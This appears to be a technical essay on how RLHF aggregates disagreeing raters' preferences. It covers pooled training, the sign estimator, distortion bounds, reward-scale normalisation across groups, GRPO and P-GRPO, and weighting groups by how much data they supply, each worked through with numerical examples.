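Reply 2 has the highest average reward, but it beats reply 1 only 50.2% of the time. Reply 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with reply 3, and reply 2 wins only 52%. When reply 3 makes up 2% of the sampled replies and the other two split the rest equally, reply 2 has the higher Borda count. When reply 3 makes up 4%, reply 1 has the higher count. More data can't remove this sensitivity to how often reply 3 is sampled, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

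In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group gives short summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. A third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival, so pooled training ranks it highest. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. A developer who cares about the worst-served group might welcome the result, since only the medium summary gets points from every group. But pooled training ranks it highest because of its narrow lead in the comparisons, and a slightly different population would have produced another winner.

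Shirali and colleagues checked whether real disagreement follows this pattern, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each option among Republicans (45% of the sample), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party (7%). "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward across people. The Borda count put the third option first, although every group ranked it second or third. A moderate change in how often each alternative appeared produced yet another winner.

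The researchers picked that question as an illustration, so their count over all 1,519 questions from 19 surveys is more informative. Changing how alternatives are sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These percentages can't be applied directly to training data, because survey answers describe the people who give them, while chatbot replies are things people receive.

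### What anonymous comparisons leave out

No method can recover the average reward for every population from anonymous comparisons, where nothing links judgements made by the same person.

In the 70/30 example, people choose the first reply 51.7% of the time. A population in which everybody prefers that reply by 0.07 points would choose it equally often. The two populations would produce the same anonymous dataset, at any size, but the average reward difference is −0.5 in the first and +0.07 in the second. A method that receives only this dataset must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

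Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for raters who always choose the reply they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any choice model in which the probability changes smoothly with the reward difference. It applies whenever there are at least two groups and two replies.

Linking just two comparisons to the same person supplies some of the missing information. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation to the pooled win rate,

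P(first reply wins) ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average reward difference, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and V is the variance of the reward difference across people. Ordinary fitting leaves out the second term, in effect assuming that everybody agrees. Two judgements by one person reveal V, because people who disagree with each other tend to agree with themselves. In the 70/30 population, a random person asked twice would choose the first reply both times with probability 37.4%. If everyone had the same preference, the figure would be 51.7% squared, or 26.7%. Dividing the excess by the square of the logistic curve's slope gives an estimate of V.

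The method fits a model to pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then uses that model to predict what would happen if the two comparisons were identical, so raters don't have to answer the same question twice. Datasets that identify raters, such as Community Alignment, already link each person's comparisons, as the method requires.

The correction is approximate, and it works poorly when people differ a lot. For the 70/30 pair, the corrected equation has three solutions at the strength the theory recommends. The one nearest the ordinary fit is +0.12, which still has the wrong sign. If the developer multiplies the correction by more than about 1.9, only a negative solution remains. Shirali and colleagues also found that stronger corrections worked better in a simulation with 40 prompts and three groups. In that simulation, ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured compromise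 replies, while the corrected version moved towards the replies with the highest average reward.

The developer can recover the average exactly if one member of each group judges every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when all the judges agree, the odds that they chose the first reply equal e raised to the sum of the groups' reward differences. A loss that uses only unanimous judgements therefore recovers the sum, with the groups weighted equally, but it discards every pair on which the judges disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the average must also discard those pairs.

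They tested this loss on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimous-only loss raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimisation, the loss raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. Both methods gained about four points, but the pooled reward model was already mostly right, even though the groups wanted incompatible lengths.

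Distributional preference learning, named in the title of Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper, fits a range of possible rewards to each reply and estimates its spread from anonymous data. In a test on Anthropic's HH dataset, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, the replies explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation on the separate halves but 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected that something was missing without data on which half each comparison came from. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs, because the method assumes a particular form for the spread. It also doesn't distinguish one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people, so a large spread doesn't show that groups want different replies.

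### How strong preferences lose weight

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a general formula for each person's effective weight. They assume that person i's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the reply, with coefficients θᵢ. If x is the first reply's features minus the second's, person i picks the first reply with probability pᵢ(x) = σ(θᵢ · x). A developer who counts people equally would ideally get the plain average of the θᵢ.

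The pooled coefficients θ̂ satisfy a balance condition like the one for a single pair of replies, except that each comparison now counts in proportion to its feature difference:

E_x[ σ(θ̂ · x) x ] = E_i E_x[ σ(θᵢ · x) x ].

Suppose that feature differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, which is to say a Gaussian distribution. A standard identity, Stein's lemma, then turns each side into the covariance matrix of x multiplied by an average gradient. The gradient of σ(θ · x) is σ′(θ · x) θ. The covariance matrix cancels, leaving

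θ̂ ∝ E_i[ wᵢ θᵢ ], where wᵢ = E_x[ pᵢ(x) (1 − pᵢ(x)) ].

p(1 − p) is the variance of a choice between two options. It peaks at 0.25 when both options are equally likely and approaches zero when the choice is certain. A person's effective weight is the average variance of their choices, so decisive people get less weight. If all the wᵢ are equal, the pooled coefficients point in the same direction as the average coefficients.

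The table shows how this affects people with preferences of different strengths. Strength is the standard deviation of a person's reward differences across pairs of replies. The third column is strength times weight, which is the size of the person's contribution to the pooled fit.

| Strength | Effective weight | Contribution to pooled fit | Contribution to a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 | 1 |
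| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 16 |

A person who feels four times as strongly counts four times as much in the plain average but less than twice as much in the pooled fit. As the strength of a person's preference grows, their weight shrinks at the same rate, so their contribution levels off at about 0.40 instead of falling to zero. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias conclude that the most decisive people are ignored in the limit, but that doesn't follow from their formula. In the 70/30 example, the minority still pulls the first reply's win rate from 73% down to 52%.

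### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a different loss. Ordinary fitting chooses rewards that match each pair's win rate as closely as possible. Their sign estimator instead chooses rewards that rank the winning reply higher in as many comparisons as possible, so in effect it follows the majority in each pair.

The method recovers the order of the average rewards if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes a reply more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Deviations from the average then cancel out, so the win rate is exactly 50% when the average reward difference is zero and above 50% when it is positive. The normal distributions that economists often use to model varied tastes are symmetric in this way.

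Ordinary fitting can miss the average even when two equal-sized groups differ from it symmetrically. Suppose half the population has coefficients (2, −1) on two features and the other half has (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature doesn't matter on average. But the first half has stronger preferences and gets less weight, so the pooled fit points about 13 degrees away from the average and gives the second feature a positive coefficient. This is consistent with a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who show that pooled training orders replies correctly under some kinds of disagreement. Their theorem requires each reply's deviations from the average to be independent of every other reply's and to have the same distribution. Here the deviations are linked through shared features, as they probably are whenever someone has a consistent taste for brevity or formality.

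The sign estimator doesn't help in the 70/30 example, which isn't symmetric. The first reply wins 51.7% of the comparisons, so following the majority also selects it. The estimator replaces the missing information about raters with an assumption about them, and the anonymous data can't show whether that assumption holds.

The researchers tested it on 200 simulated people, using profiles of real Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini read each profile and estimated how likely that person was to prefer one reply over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted coefficients for each simulated person, treated the average coefficients as the truth, and compared the two methods on a sample of the choices.

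| Measure | Ordinary pooled fitting | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ordered differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

These simulated preferences weren't designed to be symmetric, so the improvement doesn't depend on the assumption holding exactly. The improvement grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people. With the largest exaggeration, ordinary fitting misordered 18% of pairs and the sign estimator misordered 11%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts people into two, three or five clusters and fits a reward model to each, even though that method used information about which comparisons came from the same person.

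The gains are smaller than the angles suggest. At the original level of disagreement, the sign estimator corrects the order of about 3 or 4 pairs in 100, close to what Shirali and colleagues gained with their unanimous-only loss. One language model simulated all 200 people, and the preferences it assigned to two random people for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Real raters may disagree more. The estimator's exact loss is also hard to optimise, so the researchers used a smooth approximation that they sharpened during training. The estimator recovers the direction of the average coefficients but not their size, so the developer still has to tune the penalty β for moving away from the starting model.

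### How much average utility training can lose

The examples above show that pooled training can choose the wrong reply, but not how bad the choice can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the worst case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and chooses between replies by the Bradley-Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a number κ. A larger κ makes choices more predictable. If people pick their worst reply (utility 0) over their best (utility 1) 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6.

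The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained model),

where "achievable" means within the permitted distance from the starting model. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Their central result uses the quantity

D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about 2.34 when κ is 4.6. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. The proof turns the impossibility result for anonymous data into a number. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special reply and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a tiny utility from each of the other replies. The sizes of the two groups are balanced so that every reply wins half its comparisons. The data then look like coin tosses, although the special reply has an average utility D times as high as any other.

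| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | At least about κ when κ is large, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with κ |

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a reward model. It looks for a policy whose replies no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over raters. At κ = 4.6, it guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility, compared with 18% for RLHF without the closeness requirement.

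These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the 70/30 example, if each person's less preferred reply has a utility of 0 and the minority's favourite has a utility of 1, the second reply has an average utility of 0.30 and the first 0.175, so choosing the first gives a ratio of 1.7. Nash learning also chooses the first reply, because it wins more than half the time. *The Sign Estimator* describes the harm to the population as arbitrarily large as the minority's preference grows. This is compatible with these limits because a stronger preference means a larger κ, and the ratio grows in proportion to κ.

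RLHF can do far worse when the comparison data differ from what the starting model writes. Take three replies, a, b and c, with κ = 4.6. For 95% of people, c has a utility of 1, a has about 0.22 and b has 0. The other 5% value only b. Suppose c appears in the comparison data 50 times as often as a or b, while the starting model almost never writes c. Most comparisons that involve a or b are then against c. Because of the 5% who value only b, b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 5.0%, so the pooled fit ranks b above a. Training can't raise the probability of c by much, so it mainly shifts probability from a to b, even though the average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.05 for b.

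Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data follow the same distribution as the starting model's replies. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, answers that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. It reports that when the two distributions match, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When they don't match, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

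The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. The exponential loss in the earlier paper requires a severe mismatch, which the later paper also treats as the dangerous case. But they still conflict over matched data. In the coin-toss example, every comparison is uninformative whatever replies the raters see, so matching the data to the starting model can't help. If the later paper otherwise makes the same assumptions, "nearly" must allow for the factor D. It could mean a factor closer to 1 if training is allowed to move the model only a short distance.

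The difference between the papers suggests that developers can reduce the risk of pooled training failing by collecting comparisons between replies from the model they are about to train. A dataset built from other models' replies, or merged from several sources, is closer to the case in which pooled training can fail badly.

Average utility can be high while a small group does badly. In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extended the analysis to groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their algorithm adapts Nash learning so that every group, including overlapping groups, has a distortion of at most about D compared with the best fixed policy for that group alone. It needs only one comparison per person, but a small group needs a larger total sample to include enough of its members. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite reply that the trained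 model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The algorithm achieves this by giving different groups different replies, so the question of how to weight groups in a single shared model does not arise. It has to know each user's groups during training and afterwards. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, its worst-group distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A separate theorem shows that if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst-case limit stays at D.

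### Whether capping strong preferences is a mistake

Most of the apparent conflicts come from different assumptions, but the researchers also disagree about what the model should learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias consider it undesirable to give decisive people less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but also that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Pooled training caps each person's influence, so a small group of fanatics can't outweigh a large majority just by caring more.

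Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference measures how consistently someone chooses one reply over another, which need not match how much is at stake for them. A student who needs the Pell Grant will choose the reply that mentions it nearly every time, and someone who dislikes split infinitives may choose the reply without one just as consistently. The average reward and pooled training both treat these preferences as equally strong, but pooled training limits how much either can count. The anonymous comparisons contain no information that would let either method distinguish the two people.

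## Reward scale as a hidden weight

A developer who knows which group made each comparison can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons instead of pooling the data, then multiply each model by the group's welfare weight and add the results. This averages rewards instead of choice probabilities, and a group no longer gains weight by supplying more comparisons. However, the fitted rewards have no common unit, so a group whose rewards happen to be numerically large has more influence on the sum than its welfare weight alone would give it.

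### What comparisons reveal about rewards

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, but the size of the differences between rewards seems well determined, because doubling every reward would change the predicted choice probabilities.

In fact the comparisons determine it only relative to the randomness in people's choices. Let u_g be how strongly group g prefers each reply, on a scale that means the same for everyone, and let τ_g be the amount of noise in the group's choices. Then

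P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( (u_g(y₁) − u_g(y₂)) / τ_g ),

and the fitted reward is r_g = u_g / τ_g. A group that cares twice as much and chooses with twice as much noise produces the same comparisons. One point of reward is therefore whatever difference makes a group pick the better reply 73% of the time, and that difference may matter a great deal to one group and very little to another.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the function that turns reward differences into probabilities as encoding this noise, and notes that different assumptions about the noise give different objectives. These assumptions can also change which reply has the higher average reward. Suppose 79% of people choose the first of two replies 73.1% of the time, and the other 21% choose the second 98.2% of the time. The logistic curve turns these rates into reward differences of 1 and 4,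 so the second reply has the higher average. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the differences are 0.62 and 2.10, so the first reply has the higher average.

With a single reward function, the unit hardly matters, because rescaling the reward acts like a change in β and, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The same is true when every group's reward is multiplied by the same factor. Multiplying only one group's reward changes that group's influence relative to the others.

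### Halving one group's rewards

Suppose group A in the three-group example has the same preferences as before, but its members choose with twice as much noise. They now pick X over Y 73% of the time instead of 88%, so the developer fits rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 instead of 2, 0 and 1. The welfare weights are still the population shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Fitted rewards | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best reply | Effective weights of A, B, C |
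|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **1.2** | 0.6 | 1.1 | X | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| A's rewards halved | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.8** | Z | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| B's rewards tripled | 1.2 | **1.8** | 1.7 | Y | 38%, 56%, 6% |

The last column follows from rewriting the weighted sum:

Σ_g w_g r_g = Σ_g (w_g / τ_g) u_g.

A group's effective weight is its welfare weight multiplied by the scale of its fitted rewards. Halving A's scale has the same effect as halving its population share and rescaling the weights to sum to 100%. Z overtakes X once A's scale falls by only 17%, when A's members still pick X over Y 84% of the time.

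Summing separately fitted rewards favours decisive raters, whereas a pooled fit discounts them. In the third row, B's members pick Y over X 99.8% of the time, and B gets its favourite reply with only 30% of the population. Its members could exaggerate their preferences on purpose to get this result. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even in pooled training, a rater always gains by exaggerating how intense their preferences are. With separate models the gain has no limit, because a group that never chooses against Y has an unlimited fitted reward for it. Park and colleagues warn that people may give extreme feedback to gain influence. Their analysis assumes that everyone's rewards lie within the same bounds. Enforcing such bounds would limit exaggeration, but two groups could still have very different scales within them.

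The unknown noise also weakens Shirali and colleagues' argument that only a weighted sum ranks replies the same way whichever of the possible reward functions the developer fitted. Their proof assumes that the developer knows how reward differences turn into choices. If A's noise is unknown, rewards of 2, 0 and 1 with τ = 1 fit the same comparisons as rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 with τ = 0.5. X has the highest sum in the first case and Z in the second, so the sum's ranking depends on which rewards the developer fitted.

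### Whether consistency measures strength of preference

Within one person, consistent choices are probably a reasonable sign of strong preference, since people waver between replies they like about equally and rarely waver when they like one much more. Adding the fitted rewards without rescaling them applies the same reasoning across groups, which requires every group to choose with the same amount of noise. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

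A group's fitted reward scale depends partly on how carefully its members answer. If A's members answer one comparison in five at random and the rest as before, A's scale falls to about 74% of its original value. X then scores 0.88 and Z scores 0.94, so careless answers alone change the outcome. Unclear prompts, or prompts in a rater's second language, could have the same effect.

Rewards can also shrink when a model describes people's preferences badly, because a fit that treats the model's errors as randomness tends to produce smaller rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person made about 480 comparisons, including some repeated questions. People gave a different answer on 6.9% of the repeats, so no model could predict more than 93.1% of those choices. A model that was linear in the patients' features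 predicted 89.9%, and adding squared terms raised this to 92.5%. About a third of the linear model's errors on these questions therefore came from the form of the model. A group whose preferences the features describe badly would lose weight in the sum.

The number of comparisons a group made can also act as a hidden weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues add a penalty on large coefficients, a standard way to keep a model from overfitting a small sample. With a penalty of the same strength, a true difference of 2 points on a single pair is estimated as about 1.2 if the group made 10 comparisons and about 1.8 if it made 100. A developer who fits separate models to avoid weighting groups by data volume may therefore still give a smaller reward scale to groups with little data.

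Disagreement within a group also shrinks its rewards, because fitting one model to the group pools its members' preferences, just as pooled training does for the whole population. Suppose 80% of a group prefer X to Y by 4 points and 20% prefer Y to X by 4 points. The average difference across members is 2.4 points in favor of X, but the fitted difference is only 1.3.

Reward scale matters more when people disagree about the direction of their preferences than when they differ mainly in magnitude. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people differed mostly in the magnitude of their fitted preferences in the kidney data and in choices about where to send donated food. Giving some of them extra weight changes little, since they want broadly the same thing. People disagreed about the direction for the chat replies in Community Alignment and the trolley problems in the Moral Machine survey, so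 scale can decide the outcome there.

### Choosing a common unit

The simplest option is to keep the fitted scale, which assumes equal noise across groups. The other options discard the fitted scale and rescale the rewards so that some feature of them is the same for every group.

Range normalisation sets each group's least preferred reply to 0 and its favourite to 1. Summing the normalised rewards then treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for every group. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that, when people have preferences over lotteries, weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions on voting rules lead to exactly the rule of summing utilities normalised this way.

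Variance normalisation divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation across replies. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that it is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. The method assumes that the typical gap between replies matters equally to everyone, and someone must decide how much weight each reply gets when the standard deviation is calculated.

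The table applies the three options to the example, using population weights and counting every reply equally in the variance. The last column adds a fourth reply, W, which A finds abhorrent and gives −18, while B and C both give it 0.

| Unit | What it assumes is equal between groups | Original example | A's rewards halved | W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scale | Noise in choices | X | Z | X |
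| Range | Gap between best and worst reply | X | X | Y |
| Variance | Typical gap between replies | X | X | Y |

Both kinds of normalisation undo the halving of A's rewards. But adding W makes Y win under both, and Y is the reply A likes least of the original three. W increases A's range from 2 to 20, so range normalisation shrinks A's preferences among X, Y and Z to a tenth of their former size. A loses most of its influence over the other replies because of a reply nobody would want the model to give. Variance normalisation can avoid this by weighting each reply by how often the starting model writes it. If the model writes W once in 100,000 replies, A's standard deviation barely changes.

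Variance normalisation can also misfire, by ranking a small group's favourite reply above the majority's. Suppose there are 100 equally likely replies. A group with 17% of the population gives 1 point to a single reply and 0 to the others, while the remaining 83% give 1 point to each of 50 other replies. The small group's standard deviation is about 0.10 and the large group's is 0.5, so a point counts about five times as much for the small group. After weighting by population, the small group's favourite scores 1.71 and the majority's favourites score 1.66. Defenders could reply that the small group should have more influence over the only reply it wants. That is a reasonable view of equal say, but many developers would not realise they had adopted it.

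A third problem is that both methods exaggerate weak preferences. If C preferred Z to the other replies by only 0.2 points, its members would choose Z about 55% of the time. After normalisation, this preference would count as much as one that led them to choose Z 88% of the time. If a group had no preference at all, normalisation would amplify the random errors in its fitted rewards. Normalising by group also transfers influence from the minority to the majority within a divided group. In the group that split 80/20, range normalisation gives the 80% the same influence as a unanimous group of the same size.

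Whether to normalise depends on why the scales differ. Normalising corrects an error if one group's raters are noisier, but introduces one if that group cares less. Developers could get some evidence by testing each group on comparisons with a known right answer, such as correct against incorrect arithmetic. If A's raters pick the correct answer less reliably than B's, they are probably noisier, and the developer can scale A's rewards up by the ratio of A's noise to B's. This assumes that a correct answer is worth the same to everyone, which is easier to accept than assuming that both groups are equally noisy on every question.

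Another possibility is to discard scale altogether. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse methods that reduce each person's preferences to a vote for one side or the other on every question. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone feels. But when the votes have equal weight, a majority with mild preferences always beats a minority with intense ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under one such method, which in effect picks a person at random and follows their choice, average welfare can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. The loss on their four datasets was limited.

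### How training methods normalise rewards

Developers already normalise rewards, mostly to keep training stable. A widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each reply more or less likely. The "group" in the name is this batch of replies, not a group of people.

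If a developer adds up the groups' rewards before running GRPO, GRPO's normalisation can't correct their relative scale, because the sum has already fixed it. *Two is better than one* (2026) shows this with two automatic training signals that don't come from people. One lies between 0 and 1, and the size of the other depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the signals and normalised the total, the second signal dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. They therefore normalise each signal by its own mean and standard deviation over the replies to a prompt before adding the two with chosen weights.

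Applied to human groups, this method would normalise the variance of each group's rewards separately for each prompt. Every group's rewards would then be on the same scale for every prompt, including prompts where the group barely cares which reply it gets.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises plain addition for a different reason. Language models are often trained with separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a sum can hide a very low score on one of them. The method transforms each reward before adding, using a function inspired by the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, extra consumption matters enormously to someone who has almost nothing and hardly at all to someone who has plenty. Applied to group rewards, a curve of this shape would give a group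 more effective weight when the model serves it badly, but it would also require a meaningful zero point for each group, which Bradley-Terry rewards don't have.

At Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, developed a method that normalises by groups of people. P-GRPO, as they call it, sorts users into preference groups and keeps a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards seen so far for each group p. A reply with reward R gets the advantage

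(R − μ_p) / σ_p,

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm stores only three numbers per group and has a warm-up phase for groups with too few rewards to give a reliable standard deviation.

GRPO cancels a group's scale when every reply in a batch is for the same user, because it divides by the batch's standard deviation. P-GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the group's whole reward history, so it preserves differences between prompts. Suppose a group's rewards have the same mean on two prompts, but a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. GRPO gives both prompts equally large advantages, while P-GRPO makes the advantages on the first prompt ten times as large as those on the second. P-GRPO's method is close to the variance normalisation that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend, with each reply weighted by how often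 the model writes it.

The example that Wang and colleagues use to motivate P-GRPO doesn't show this benefit. In it, replies from three preference groups pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO the average size of the advantage is 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, so the third group has the most influence on training, and they say that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But their calculation assumes that each batch has the same mean and standard deviation as its group's history, and in that case P-GRPO produces the same three numbers. The two methods differ only when a batch's mean or standard deviation differs from the group's history.

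The main experiment used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 users. Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, saw a user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history and had to pick the film the user watched next. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by their demographic details.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
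| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, half the cluster labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| P-GRPO, all cluster labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

P-GRPO's gain of 3.8 points over GRPO was statistically significant and disappeared when the cluster labels were random, so the clusters seem to matter. The evidence that the method treats groups more equally is weaker. P-GRPO narrowed the gap between groups by only about one point, and a version with a single running mean and standard deviation for all users had a smaller gap of 10.1 points, with 73.0% accuracy. The paper gives a second pair of accuracies for choosing among four films, 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO, which would reduce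 the gain to 2.0 points.

In three writing tasks with the same model, P-GRPO raised the score for word overlap with reference texts by 0.6 to 3.1 points out of 100. Two language-model judges preferred its output to GRPO's 50–56% of the time for descriptions of music and 67–75% for book reviews. Scores on a standard general-knowledge benchmark were essentially unchanged for Qwen3-8B and fell by up to 0.6 points for a smaller model.

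These experiments don't test the case where groups want different replies from one shared model. P-GRPO's model sees a profile, a viewing history or, for book reviews, the star rating it should write for, so it can answer each cluster differently. The rewards were for correct predictions and similarity to reference texts. Both use the same unit for every cluster, so the clusters' reward scales differed only because some clusters were harder to predict. P-GRPO also doesn't change how many training examples each cluster has, so a cluster with ten times as many examples still contributes about ten times as much to the updates.

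## Weighting by data volume on purpose

Pooled training weights groups by data volume by default, but a developer could also choose these weights deliberately. Someone defending the choice could argue that more data gives a more accurate reward, that people who supply more comparisons have more at stake, or that the method works without records of anyone's age, country or politics.

### Accuracy

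If every group has the same reward function, each comparison is equally good evidence about it, so counting all comparisons equally gives the most precise estimate. Giving extra weight to a group with little data would only amplify that group's random errors.

The argument weakens when the groups want different things. Suppose a developer wants to count two groups equally, but one supplies 9,000 comparisons and the other supplies 1,000 of the same kind. The first group picks the more formal reply 60% of the time and the second picks it 40% of the time, so the correct rate is 50%. Volume weighting gives 58%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, while equal weighting gives 50%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. In a dataset of this size, volume weighting is more accurate only if the groups' rates differ by less than about 1.7 points. With 90 and 10 comparisons, it is more accurate up to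 a difference of about 17 points. The accuracy argument for volume weighting therefore weakens as the developer collects more data.

A developer can also learn from prolific raters without giving them more weight. Park and colleagues model each person's reward as a set of personal coefficients applied to a shared numerical description of the replies. Everyone's comparisons train the shared description, while each person's comparisons determine their coefficients. The developer can then combine the individual rewards with any weights. The method works if raters differ enough to provide information about every feature in the description. When raters have very little data, Park and colleagues sort them into clusters instead, which gives each model more data but mixes people whose preferences differ.

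Comparisons also vary in how informative they are. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion and form preferences on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. More data averages out random errors but does not remove this bias.

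In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested whether weighting individual comparisons unequally could reduce a trained model's error. Their method starts with equal weights, calculates how changing each one would affect the model's error on a small trusted dataset, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The training data were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. With trusted data on science, mathematics and coding, the learned weights reduced the loss on unseen comparisons by 15%.

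So counting every comparison equally doesn't always minimise error, even when accuracy is the only goal. But this method needs a trusted dataset, and someone has to decide whose judgements go into it. That is fairly easy for mathematics, where a program can check many of the answers. For questions about politics or tone, choosing the trusted raters would amount to choosing the groups' weights.

### Use as a measure of stake

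The second defence applies to comparisons that come from users. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Someone who asks a chat assistant 50 questions a day is exposed to its faults far more often than someone who asks one a month, so the principle seems to give the heavy user more weight.

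The principle itself is disputed. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes faces serious objections, and they defend a different criterion based on personal autonomy. Even if the principle is right, use is an imperfect measure of stakes. Someone who asks a single question about chest pain may have more at stake than someone who asks for a hundred limericks. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify extra power, so a person doesn't gain a larger stake just by caring enough to leave feedback.

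Use also depends on how well the model already serves people, so those who leave because it serves them badly lose influence over whether it improves. Suppose use in the three-group example starts in proportion to population, so the model gives X, which is worth nothing to B and C. If half of B's and C's members then stop using the product, A's share of use rises from 60% to 75%, and X's lead over Z grows from 0.1 to 0.44.

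The number of comparisons a person supplies is an even less direct measure, because it depends on how often they answer requests for feedback. The table shows two groups that receive a request in 1% of their conversations.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8 million | 2 million |
| Requests for a comparison | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of requests answered | 2% | 20% |
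| Comparisons supplied | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Weight by use | 80% | 20% |
| Weight by comparisons | 29% | 71% |

The second group might answer more often because its members have more free time or because the replies annoy them. A developer who believes heavy users deserve more weight should measure use from the product's logs and scale each group's comparisons to match. The developer must still choose a unit, since counting requests gives a programmer who runs automated agents far more weight than counting days of use would.

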